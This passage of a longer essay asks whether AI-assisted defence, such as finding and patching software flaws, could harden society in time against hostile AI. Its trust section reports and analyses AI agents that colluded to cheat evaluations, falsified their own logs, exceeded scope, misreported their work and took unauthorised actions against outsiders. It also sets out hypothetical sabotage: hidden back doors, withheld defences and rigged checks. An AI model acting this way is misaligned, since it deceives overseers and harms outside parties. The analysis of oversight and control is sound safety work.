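It also recommends building software around existing models to make them better at a particular task, even if the next model will make that software obsolete. A few months of better screening could be worth the expense if they come at the right time.

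How much time this gains depends on what the market would have done anyway. Forethought expects a gain of only weeks or a few months for applications that are obviously profitable or fashionable, but many months or even years for neglected ones. That is a reason to fund screening of orders for biological materials before funding another tool for programmers. Unlike a pause, such a project also doesn't need a rival's agreement.

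The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about incentives rather than on a measured case of the reversal. It applies only where the two dates were already close, and the relevant date is when a protection is in use, which may be long after it first works. If the water company needs a year to install a repair, a tool that finds the flaw four months earlier lets it finish four months earlier, which may still be too late. Adoption is therefore the most important lever for slow-moving organisations, even though it has the least to do with AI.

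### Whether six months is decisive

In the scenarios so far, the defenders have had the better AI. In their dispute over *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Davidson considered the opposite case, in which the defenders' trustworthy AI is six months behind a hostile one. Kokotajlo worried that the stronger AI could think of an attack the defenders had missed or sabotage their countermeasures, while Davidson's argument relied on how long it takes to build anything physical.

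Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the hostile AI needs three years to build the robots and factories for a takeover, and the defenders need two years to put sensors and air filters in most buildings. If the defenders start six months late, they still finish six months early. But if the hostile AI can strike after one year, the defenders lose even if they start on the same day. A six-month difference changes the result only when the two projects would otherwise finish within six months of each other.

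That supports Davidson, as long as the lead doesn't alter the other numbers, but Kokotajlo argues that it would. An AI that is better at politics than any human could persuade a government to postpone the filters, or help its maker buy the company that produces them, and the defenders' two years might become five. He expected power to be highly concentrated by then, with rival companies merged or driven out of business. Davidson seems to have the better argument on the physical timetable alone, but that offers little comfort if the hostile AI can change the timetable.

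Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was rapidly improving itself. At least one of them would still need a trustworthy AI, though, and he expected that making one would take more than three months, so the company that did this work would fall behind. Davidson thought that falling behind would matter less because physical change is slow. He saw this as a reason not to merge all the companies into one project, since with several projects the world might be safe even if only one solved alignment. Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that if none of them did, the hostile AIs could cooperate against humanity and share what they won.

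People can install air filters and secure power grids without waiting for any of these systems. The more of this work they finish beforehand, the less the trustworthy AI will have to do later, and the less opportunity a hostile AI will have to obstruct it.

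## Whether the AI doing the work can be trusted

Premise 2 says that people can trust the AI's work, or check it. Trust can mean three different things here:

- **Good motives:** the system is trying to do what its operators want.
- **Limited power:** whatever the system is trying to do, it lacks the skill or the access to cause serious harm.
- **Checkable work:** people can tell whether the result is good without relying on the system that produced it.

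Carlsmith distinguishes between controlling an AI's motives and controlling its options. Similarly, a shop owner might trust a manager because she is honest and a new assistant because he has no key to the safe. Even an AI with excellent motives can write a faulty patch, so its work still needs checking, just as the owner might have someone count the boxes a supplier delivers.

### Writing a patch and ranking priorities

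Suppose an AI tells a water company that an over-long message can crash its pump controller, and offers twelve changed lines of code to prevent this. The engineers can send the message to a test copy of the controller before and after the change. They can also rerun the usual tests to check that the pumps still start and stop, and ask someone else to read the twelve lines. For some programs, a proof checker can do part of this checking automatically. None of these checks depends on the AI's motives. It is also easy to limit the AI's power, because it needs only a copy of the code and can work on a machine with no connection to the pumps or the internet.

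A patch could fix one flaw and secretly add a back door. Suppose an AI hides back doors in 10 of 1,000 patches, and reviewers have a 90 per cent chance of catching each one. On average one gets through, but the chance that reviewers miss all ten is one in ten billion, and a single discovery would probably make the company stop using the AI. A careful saboteur would do better to try only once, with a 10 per cent chance of success. These figures hold only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If reviewers always overlook one kind of back door, all ten could get through.

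Engineers can confirm a flaw that the AI reports, but it is much harder to know whether the AI has reported every flaw it found. They can partly check this by planting flaws and counting how many the AI reports. This works only if the AI can't tell the planted flaws from the real ones.

Suppose a government can afford three of ten defensive programmes and asks an AI to rank them. The AI puts power grids, hospital software and vaccine factories at the top, and air filters fifth. Nobody can check this ranking with a before-and-after test. Even ten years later, whether a pandemic had occurred wouldn't show whether air filters belonged in fifth place. Experts also disagree about such lists, so a bad ranking can look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

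Officials can check some parts of the AI's work, such as the costs and the arithmetic. Carlsmith notes that forecasting gives unusually concrete feedback. Officials could therefore also score the AI on hundreds of questions whose answers arrive within months. But a good record on those questions would be little evidence that the AI's estimate of the risk of a pandemic in 2035 is accurate. An AI with bad motives could also answer all of those questions honestly and distort only the pandemic estimate.

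Limiting the AI's power gives little protection, because even an isolated AI could leave a country without air filters if officials followed its bad ranking. The government therefore has to rely mostly on the AI's motives. These are the hardest thing to establish, because an AI with bad motives has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks people are testing it.

### The sabotage objection

The researcher Abram Demski stressed this weakness in the discussion that followed Kokotajlo's response to Buterin. He argued that Buterin's defences would have to come from AI, and that in *AI 2027* all the best AIs belong to one coalition. Those AIs could fail to produce any defence that would stop their takeover, or produce a poor version of it. He doubted that having hundreds of AI companies would solve the problem, since they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

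A poor design from an AI is easier to catch than a design it never proposes. An air filter that lets too much through will fail a laboratory test, whoever designed it, but there is nothing to test if the AI never proposes the filter.

Davidson's test for whether an AI is holding back compares its list of projects with one from human experts. He expected that an AI that held back would risk being caught, as it would if it deliberately did poor AI safety research. The company could then train it to stop, which might also remove its bad motives. He admitted that a company like OpenBrain probably wouldn't make the effort, and that it was unclear how much the comparison would help if it did.

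Kokotajlo made the comparison with OpenAI's governance to show that people can see a gap and still not act on it. OpenBrain's employees would be unable to tell whether an AI was behaving reasonably, if not quite as they'd like, or plotting against them. Some would conclude that it was plotting, but too few to change the company's course.

Finnveden replied that the analogy depends on how much pressure the doubters can apply. A few non-profits would have little effect on OpenAI, but the United States government and most of civil society together would have a large one. He thought a company's influence over its AI was more like the second case. This reply led Kokotajlo to make his concession about a company that distrusts its AI. Kokotajlo had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI and a few lower-ranking employees who were worried.

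Finnveden seems right about the balance of power, since a company can retrain its AI or switch it off. The rest of the dispute is mostly about people. A company could settle part of it before asking the AI for a list, by writing down which omissions would count as suspicious, who will compare the lists and what will happen if the AI fails. That would make a bad result harder to explain away.

Davidson's test can only catch an AI withholding ideas that experts have had, and no procedure removes this limit. Experts today can name most of the obvious defences, so the test is useful with near-term AI. But a far more capable AI might withhold an idea that no expert has thought of.

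Others in the discussion expected checking to fail altogether at that stage. Thane Ruthenis argued that a superintelligence would rig any tool it gave us for verifying its promises, and that it might even use a mathematical proof to exploit an error in the program that checks it. Finnveden thought we would probably become unable to judge which technical proposals would leave humans in charge. Davidson was less sure, because people might still have evidence they could understand, such as an experiment showing that an AI knew the right answer and didn't give it.

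### How agents behaved in 2026

The July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began as a test of their hacking skill. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were not supposed to be able to communicate with one another. About 1,200 found a way and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

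OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to pass them. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. In a summary of the same work, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". He attributes most of the activity to an unreleased model and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model and that the company didn't know about the attack until a week after it happened.

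In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions. The falsifications were small, and Greenblatt describes the ones they saw as tests that were easy to notice, but a reviewer who relies on a log needs to know that the AI can't change it. The investigators also had over a thousand extremely long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) quotes them as rating the AI reviewers' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. People need AI to check that much material, so the AI that checks it must be trustworthy too.

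A smaller incident came to light on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and agents using GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

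In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to press for its approval. The project's human maintainer refused the code, so the check worked even in this hostile version of the patch example. However, AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made it look as if the agents could complete the task only by going out of bounds. But agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed, and AISI can't yet say how far they believed the scenario was fictional.

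The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The agent pursues the goal it was given and ignores everything its owner forgot to mention. The sabotage objection, by contrast, concerns an AI that works against the goal itself. Neither incident showed an AI withholding a defence to protect its own plans, but they did show that agents can cooperate without permission, falsify records and try to deceive a reviewer, all of which would be useful to a saboteur.

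AI models do not always follow explicit rules. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it against simulated targets with OpenAI's usual safeguards off. Astra completed an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested less. In some tests, Astra continued after AISI had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. Astra may have suspected that it was in a simulation, but AISI noted that it was still failing to follow instructions.

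OpenAI ran into a related problem with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September it announced that it would not release the model in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work. Inaccurate reports are especially awkward for defenders, because an engineer who reads "I changed only the message check" will review only the message check and miss any other changes.

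The trouble extended beyond two companies. In October, agents in a test by the firm Trajectory Labs tried to break into Epoch AI's website and posed as its employees. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that the testers had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not independently confirmed this.

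### When the best defenders break bounds

The persistence that helps a model find hidden security flaws may also lead it to overstep its limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at respecting limits. Jain said it was difficult to balance the two.

Some evidence suggests that training can separate them. In November Anthropic published Siren, a test that gives its models routine tasks in deliberately weak enclosures with something useful left outside. Recent models looked or reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of more than 1,700 scenarios, but in about 2 per cent or fewer when their instructions described the enclosure and its rules. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) also gives rates of 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5, 12.7 per cent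 for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for the newest models, but doesn't explain how these fit with the overall range. The trend is encouraging, but Anthropic was testing its own models, and Astra's behaviour in AISI's simulation shows that clear rules may not be enough for every model.

Training can also have side effects. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that, according to OpenAI, the behaviour may have come from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

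Until developers can show that a model's motives are reliable, defenders have to limit what it can do and give it work they can check. The water company, or more likely the firm that makes its pumps, could put a copy of the software on an isolated machine, let the AI search it, and allow out only a report and a proposed patch. OpenAI adopted similar precautions for its own use of GPT-6.2 Astra, its November release, including stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does and an alignment test before internal use. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that when OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems in the autumn, it cut off their internet access.

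Isolation makes an AI's work slower and less thorough. A sealed AI can study the controller's code but not the live pumps, so it will miss mistakes in how the company has connected them. Someone also has to bring the software in and carry the patch out. If that adds a month to each job, it uses up a sixth of a six-month lead over attackers. Small organisations may not manage isolation safely at all, since even OpenAI took a week to learn of the Hugging Face attack and AISI had no live monitoring of its test. This is an argument for keeping the strongest models with a few expert teams. OpenAI limited Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

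The reviewer can be less capable than the system that wrote the patch, because checking twelve lines is easier than finding the flaw. A weaker model with a better record could do much of the review, and a person could then check the patch. Another copy of the same model would be a poor choice, because in July agents working on the same task teamed up to cheat. A different company's model is better, though Finnveden worried that misaligned AIs from separate developers might still cooperate. Davidson thought that even one AI willing to inform on the others could expose them, and that people could offer it a deal to inform.

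These arrangements help the government with ten programmes to rank much less. It can ask several AIs for lists, have experts compare them with their own, and leave the decision to people. But Carlsmith warns that delegating work even to a well-behaved AI can weaken people's understanding and control. If officials spend several years letting AI rank their priorities, they may no longer be able to write the independent list that Davidson's test requires.

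## The attack surface and the size of the job

Even a perfectly trustworthy AI could never finish hardening a civilization with unlimited weak points. Premise 3 is that the weak points, or at least the ones that matter, are finite. Nobody can judge that premise without some idea of how much there is to defend.

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could enter or harm it. The water company's includes its customer login page, staff inboxes, the radio link to a remote pumping station, the laptop a contractor plugs in, and the supplier whose updates the pumps accept.

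The attack surface is different from the number of vulnerabilities, because the login page is part of the attack surface even if its code is perfect. It is also different from exposure, which is how easily an attacker can reach a given point. A faulty controller is far more exposed on the open internet than in a locked room with no network cable. Consequence is a separate matter too, and means how much harm a break-in would do. A break-in at the billing system costs the company money, while one at the equipment that doses chlorine could poison a town.

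If the company removes the radio link, its attack surface shrinks even though nobody has found or repaired a flaw. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the American standards agency NIST and two universities, gives two examples of this approach. In one, researchers removed 50 to 85 per cent of the attack surface of an operating system's core by leaving out parts that a particular computer didn't need. In the other, a company used AI to help remove a fifth of the code that a stranger can reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a program for controlling distant computers.

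### Counting what there is to defend

To estimate civilization's attack surface, someone would have to list its software, the devices that run it, the machinery those devices control and the suppliers they all depend on. Nobody has a complete list of any of these, but there are partial counts:

- **Code.** The archive Software Heritage had collected more than 20 billion distinct source files by 2025. It holds only code that is publicly available, so the program in the water company's pumps is probably missing, while a great many abandoned student projects are included.
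- **Devices.** The research firm IoT Analytics estimated that there were about 21 billion connected devices in 2025, not counting computers and phones. The total doesn't show which of them run outdated software.
- **Industrial control systems.** In 2024 the security firm Censys found about 145,000 control-system services that anyone could reach over the internet. That leaves out systems on private networks, which an attacker may still reach through an employee's email.
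- **Key suppliers.** SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, reported in 2024 that 150 companies supplied about 90 per cent of the technology it could see from outside. A small firm that makes the only controller for a certain pump wouldn't appear among them, however much a town depended on it.

Even complete lists would leave out the connections between the items. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex systems with little slack, separate failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. For example, the pumps need electricity, but the engineers who restore electricity need mobile phones, and the phone masts need electricity too.

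### The flow of known flaws

Known vulnerabilities are easier to count, because each has a CVE number. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 up to early November. All of 2025 had 48,244, according to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026). The 2026 total passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026). New records rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October, by Lbath and colleagues' count.

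These are counts of reported flaws, so they are a poor measure of how many exist. A program with few CVEs may be well written, or nobody may have looked at it carefully. The counts also don't reflect how many people a flaw affects, since one CVE may be in a browser on a billion computers and another in a plug-in with forty users.

It is also hard to tell how much of the increase comes from AI. Records that list an AI system as the finder make up only 2.4 to 2.8 per cent of the total in each quarter of 2026, but most records don't list any tool. The new flaws don't seem to be mostly trivial, since the share rated critical or high rose from 46 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent between July and October 2026. The number of records that companies and projects issued for their own software grew 2.8 times, while the number from third parties such as independent researchers grew 1.6 times. Lbath and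 colleagues take this as a sign that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far. If so, that is encouraging, because owners can usually fix the flaws they find.

### Whether the flaws run out

More than twenty years ago, the security researcher Eric Rescorla asked in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* whether searching for flaws makes software noticeably safer. He counted the flaws people found in four operating system releases, including Windows NT 4.0, as each one aged. The counts should have fallen if the supply of flaws were running out, but he found no clear fall in any of the four. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. His data couldn't rule out that people would keep finding flaws at the same rate for a very long time.

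That would make repair less useful than it sounds, because announcing a flaw also tells attackers about it. In Rescorla's simple model, finding and announcing a flaw reduces the expected damage only if

*p × (private damage + public damage) > public damage*

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. Private damage is what attackers do while only they know about it, and public damage is what they do between the announcement and when everyone has installed the patch. If private damage is 50 and public damage is 100, *p* has to be more than two thirds. When there are a great many flaws, *p* is much lower.

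In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) reported a more hopeful result for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for checking their code carefully. They followed it through fifteen versions over seven and a half years and found strong statistical evidence that vulnerability reports were declining. About 61 per cent of the code in the latest version predated the period they studied. In new or altered code, people had reported at most 33 vulnerabilities per million lines, though this figure was bound to rise as more were found.

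The two results are compatible, because a small system under constant review may run low on flaws while a large commercial one does not. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the browser Firefox. Both became more secure, but newer code was not necessarily safer than older code when it was written.

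New code matters because it keeps replacing the flaws that people remove. If a program has 1,000 flaws, and each year loses 200 and gains 150, removing them all will take twenty years. If AI doubles the repairs to 400 a year but careless AI-written code also adds 400, the number of flaws will never fall. Velasco reports in *Firefox Maker Mozilla Says AI Could End the Era of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that Mozilla acknowledged a similar risk in a note below its optimistic announcement: AI might make code so hard to understand that bugs grow more complex as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

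Mozilla's announcement, *The zero-days are numbered*, gives a reason to be careful with the older studies. Shi and colleagues' data on Firefox ended in 2020, with the browser apparently getting safer. According to the announcement, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 helped Mozilla's engineers fix 22 security flaws in early 2026, and soon afterwards an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found another 271. Many flaws had evidently remained even as the number of reports fell. Reports may have fallen only because people had found most of what their existing methods could easily find.

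Mozilla draws the opposite lesson, that defenders can now expect to finish the job. It argues that the attack surface "isn't infinite", and that attackers lose their main advantage once defenders can find flaws as cheaply as attackers can. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as writing "we can finally find them all". His evidence is that Mythos could find every kind of flaw that human experts find. That is impressive, but it can't show how many flaws neither Mythos nor the experts can find.

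The set of all security flaws may not even be well defined. *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) argues that no program or specification fully captures what people want. Suppose the water company's software lets any engineer change the pressure in any district. Whether that is a flaw depends on who is supposed to have that power, which may not be written in the code. Saxe adds that modern programs depend on other organisations' programs, whose code the owner can't see.

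The public records for 2026 don't settle whether undiscovered flaws are running out. Lbath and colleagues found no sign of exhaustion in the code whose age they could establish. Severe flaws at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often per month between July and October as in 2025. However, the age is known for only 2 to 3 per cent of records outside the Linux kernel. We should also expect a surge soon after a better search tool arrives, whether the supply of flaws is large or small. A sustained fall in discoveries while people kept searching just as hard would be better evidence that flaws were running out.

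### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also roughly estimate how many flaws remain in a program. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Ana and Ben search the same program separately. Ana finds 200 flaws, Ben finds 150, and 30 flaws are on both lists. Ana therefore found 30 of Ben's 150, or a fifth. If Ben's list is a fair sample of all the flaws, Ana found about a fifth of those too, so her 200 must be a fifth of the total:

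*total ≈ Ana's flaws × Ben's flaws / flaws in common = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000*

Together they have found 320 different flaws, which leaves about 680 undiscovered. Even under ideal conditions the estimate is rough. If they had happened to find 25 flaws in common, the estimated total would have been 1,200, and with 35 it would have been about 860.

The method assumes that the program doesn't change during the search, that both people search all of it, and that someone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. It also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, and that Ben is no more likely to find the flaws Ana finds than any others. Rescorla's model relied on similar assumptions, and a critic on a mailing list told him that in practice people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla agreed in 2004 that the question needed more study.

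AI makes the last two assumptions much less realistic. If two copies of one model replace Ana and Ben, each might find 60 per cent of a program's 300 easy flaws and 5 per cent of its 700 hard ones. Each list would then have about 215 flaws, with about 110 in common. The formula would give a total of about 420, less than half the true 1,000, because both copies find mostly easy flaws. Models from different companies may have the same problem if they were trained on similar code and published vulnerabilities.

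AI can also miss flaws because there are others nearby. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files containing different numbers of flaws. Llama-3.3-70B found 94 per cent of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 62 per cent in files with three. In files with nine, the models typically found three or four. These models were much weaker than Mythos, so the percentages are out of date. If the pattern persists, estimates based on AI searches will be least accurate for the code with the most flaws.

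The formula can instead overestimate the number of flaws if AI agents divide the work. If Ana and Ben had mostly searched different parts of the program and found only five flaws in common, the formula would have given 6,000.

This is also why nobody can simply put the duplicates from a company's public ledger into the formula. In Anthropic's ledger for Project Glasswing, VulnCheck saw duplicates rise from 2 in September to more than 1,650 in November, among 37,966 findings. But the formula also needs another searcher's full list of flaws in the same software. Using all of the year's CVEs as that list would give about 2.1 million flaws, a meaningless total because many CVEs concern products that Anthropic never scanned. The number of duplicates also depends on how long findings wait and when somebody checks them against other reports.

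A better test would have two different AI systems independently search the same frozen copy of a program, then have people match the vulnerabilities on their complete lists. The systems would probably miss some of the same vulnerabilities, so the result would be more useful as a minimum than as an estimate of the total.

But shared blind spots have one advantage for defenders. If criminals use the same models as the water company's supplier, they will tend to find the same flaws, so each repair is more likely to remove one they would have used. Human searchers seem to have rarely found the same flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscovered only about 5.7 per cent of secretly held flaws each year. At that rate, a flaw would stay secret for about 17 years on average. In October 2026, by contrast, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language used to build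 websites, within six weeks. This is only one case, but the developers of Linux now ask people to treat any bug they find with AI as already public.

Premise 3 therefore depends on how many flaws attackers can find with the tools and money they have, which may be far fewer than the number that exist. Defenders could plausibly fix all the flaws that attackers can find with one generation of models. The increase from 22 flaws found in Firefox to 271 suggests how much work the next generation might add, although the comparison wasn't controlled and Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

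### How concentration shrinks the job

Most programs contain code that their makers didn't write. A library is ready-made code that many programs share, for example to encrypt messages or read image files. If 1,000 programs use a library with 50 flaws, defenders have to find and fix 50 flaws instead of 50,000, but they still have to get the repaired library into all 1,000 programs.

Some of this shared software is extremely common. Hendrix and Faler mention a serious flaw that became known in November 2026 in Java, a programming language that about 90 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use. A few large organisations also handle much of the work. Two thirds of the increase in CVEs in 2026 came from six issuers, including Microsoft, Oracle and the Linux kernel. This slightly overstates the concentration, because GitHub, another of the six, issues records for many unrelated projects.

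But concentration also means that a single missed flaw can open thousands of organisations to attack at once. And concentration doesn't help with rare programs like the one in the water company's pumps. Each of these needs its own search, and searching them all could take far longer than searching the famous libraries.

### The Year 2000 repairs

The closest precedent for repairing so much software at once is the work on the Year 2000 problem. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or reject a delivery. The consultancy Gartner estimated that fixing this would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, roughly twice that in today's money. The US Department of Commerce put the American share at about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001. Most of the work took around five years.

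Fixing the Y2K bug was in several ways easier than hardening. Everyone knew what kind of flaw to look for, and a company could test its repairs by setting a computer's clock forward. The deadline was public and fixed. Above all, no opponent was looking for the dates programmers had missed. Countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, so people still argue about how much of the spending was necessary.

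AI could now do much of the code reading that programmers did by hand in the 1990s, but organisations still need people to test and install the fixes. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Jacobs writes in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* that executives at large technology companies told Holley they expected to move thousands of engineers to such work for months. The Year 2000 work shows that societies can check most of their important software when they take a deadline seriously. But that work had to succeed only once, and it took about five years, ten times the six-month lead that defenders might have over attackers.

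### Weak points that nobody has listed

Software has a catalogue of its known flaws, but there is no similar catalogue of the hospitals that would run out of oxygen first in a pandemic, or of the ministries where one absent official could delay an order for vaccines. Some of these lists would be dangerous to publish, because an attacker could use them to decide where to start. Biology also has no equivalent of a fixed version of a program that two teams can search for flaws.

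The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, from Gandhi and colleagues, measures such weaknesses indirectly. Users choose a risk, such as a biological attack, and gather indicators, which are measurable facts that stand in for something they can't observe. The data can come from official statistics, outside experts or questionnaires that local officials fill in. The framework sorts the indicators into three groups. It uses "vulnerability" to describe a whole society instead of a single flaw.

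| Group | What it covers | Examples for a biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make a society easier to harm | Poor health, crowded cities, extremist groups, easy access to dangerous materials |
| Coping capacity | Means of responding and recovering straight afterwards | Emergency plans, trained medics, stockpiles of medicine |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce the danger over the years | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, sharing of warnings, long-term planning |

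For institutions, the framework suggests broader indicators, such as how much tax a government collects relative to the economy and how impartial its public services are. Analysts could use these to identify a weak state, but not to find the ministry with the absent official.

In their trial on Australia, Gandhi and colleagues found the Global Health Security Index useful for biological risks because it publishes detailed scores. But high scores don't guarantee a good response. In 2019 the index ranked the United States and Britain first and second for preparedness, and both then suffered very high death tolls from Covid.

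It is also hard to decide how much each indicator should count. Stockpiles are little use if nobody is trained to distribute them, but in a total score, large stockpiles could make up for a lack of training. Gandhi and colleagues did not try to calculate a total for Australia. They also considered including the risk of losing control of advanced AI, but left it out because the necessary definitions were still underdeveloped. The framework therefore can't yet measure how ready a country is for that risk, which is the threat behind the strong conclusion.

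## Patching, from a flaw found to a machine fixed

Finding a flaw protects nobody until repaired software is running on the machines that had it. Premise 4 says that this will happen in time. Suppose a hospital's scanners use a free library that reads image files, and the library has a flaw. Eight steps lie between the flaw and a safe scanner:

1. Find the flaw. An AI notices that the library never checks the length of an image's title.
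2. Reproduce it. Someone makes an image with an enormous title and confirms that it crashes the library.
3. Rate it as low, medium, high or critical, depending on how easily an attacker could use it and what they would gain.
4. Report it privately to the library's maintainers, who usually get about 90 days before the finder publishes the details.
5. Write the fix. A maintainer adds the missing check and looks for the same mistake nearby.
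6. Test that the bad image now does no harm and that ordinary images still open.
7. Release a new version of the library.
8. Install it. The scanner's manufacturer has to build the new version into its own software, test that, and issue an update, which the hospital then has to put on every scanner.

AI has sped up the first two steps the most. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that several organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. AI can often write a working exploit, which makes a report much quicker to confirm. It is noticeably worse at rating flaws. It also drafts reports and fixes, but people still have to correct many of them.

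Some large companies have also begun to release fixes faster. Anthropic mentions a release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks with more than five times the usual number of patches. But customers then have more patches to test and install, so speeding up the seventh step can make the eighth harder.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The cleanest test of the middle steps was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, held in August 2025. Seven teams entered AI systems that had to work without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. A system scored points for producing an input that triggered a flaw, and for writing a patch that stopped the input from triggering it and kept the program working.

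According to DARPA, the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws, roughly four fifths of the total, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. Each task required a system to examine a program, or a change to one, and cost about $152 on average.

AI patched 43 of the 54 flaws it found in the contest, but that result makes patching look easier than it is. The totals combine the best results of seven teams, so each system did worse by itself. The organisers could also check every patch automatically, and nobody had to persuade a busy volunteer to read a report. A contest patch counted as finished once it passed its tests, but the hospital's scanners would stay vulnerable until someone installed it.

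### Project Glasswing's record

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, provides a record of what happens after AI finds a flaw. The launch statement, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes several finds, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another flaw, in the widely used video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and sat in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers had patched both by the time of the statement, so for a few well-known flaws, AI discovery led quickly to a fix.

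Doing this thousands of times has been much harder. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, with occasional help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6 per cent were real, though only 62.4 per cent deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic had reported 530 flaws of that severity to maintainers, who had patched 75.

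Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were already overloaded. A few had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. According to Anthropic, high and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably includes only flaws that had already been patched. It will rise if the remaining flaws are harder to fix.

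The 75 patches cannot be compared with later counts, which cover flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relays comparable totals for May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the September figures, and Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives those for November. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of each flaw it has reported or plans to report, which shows far fewer fixes than the dashboard.

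| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

### VulnCheck's criticism

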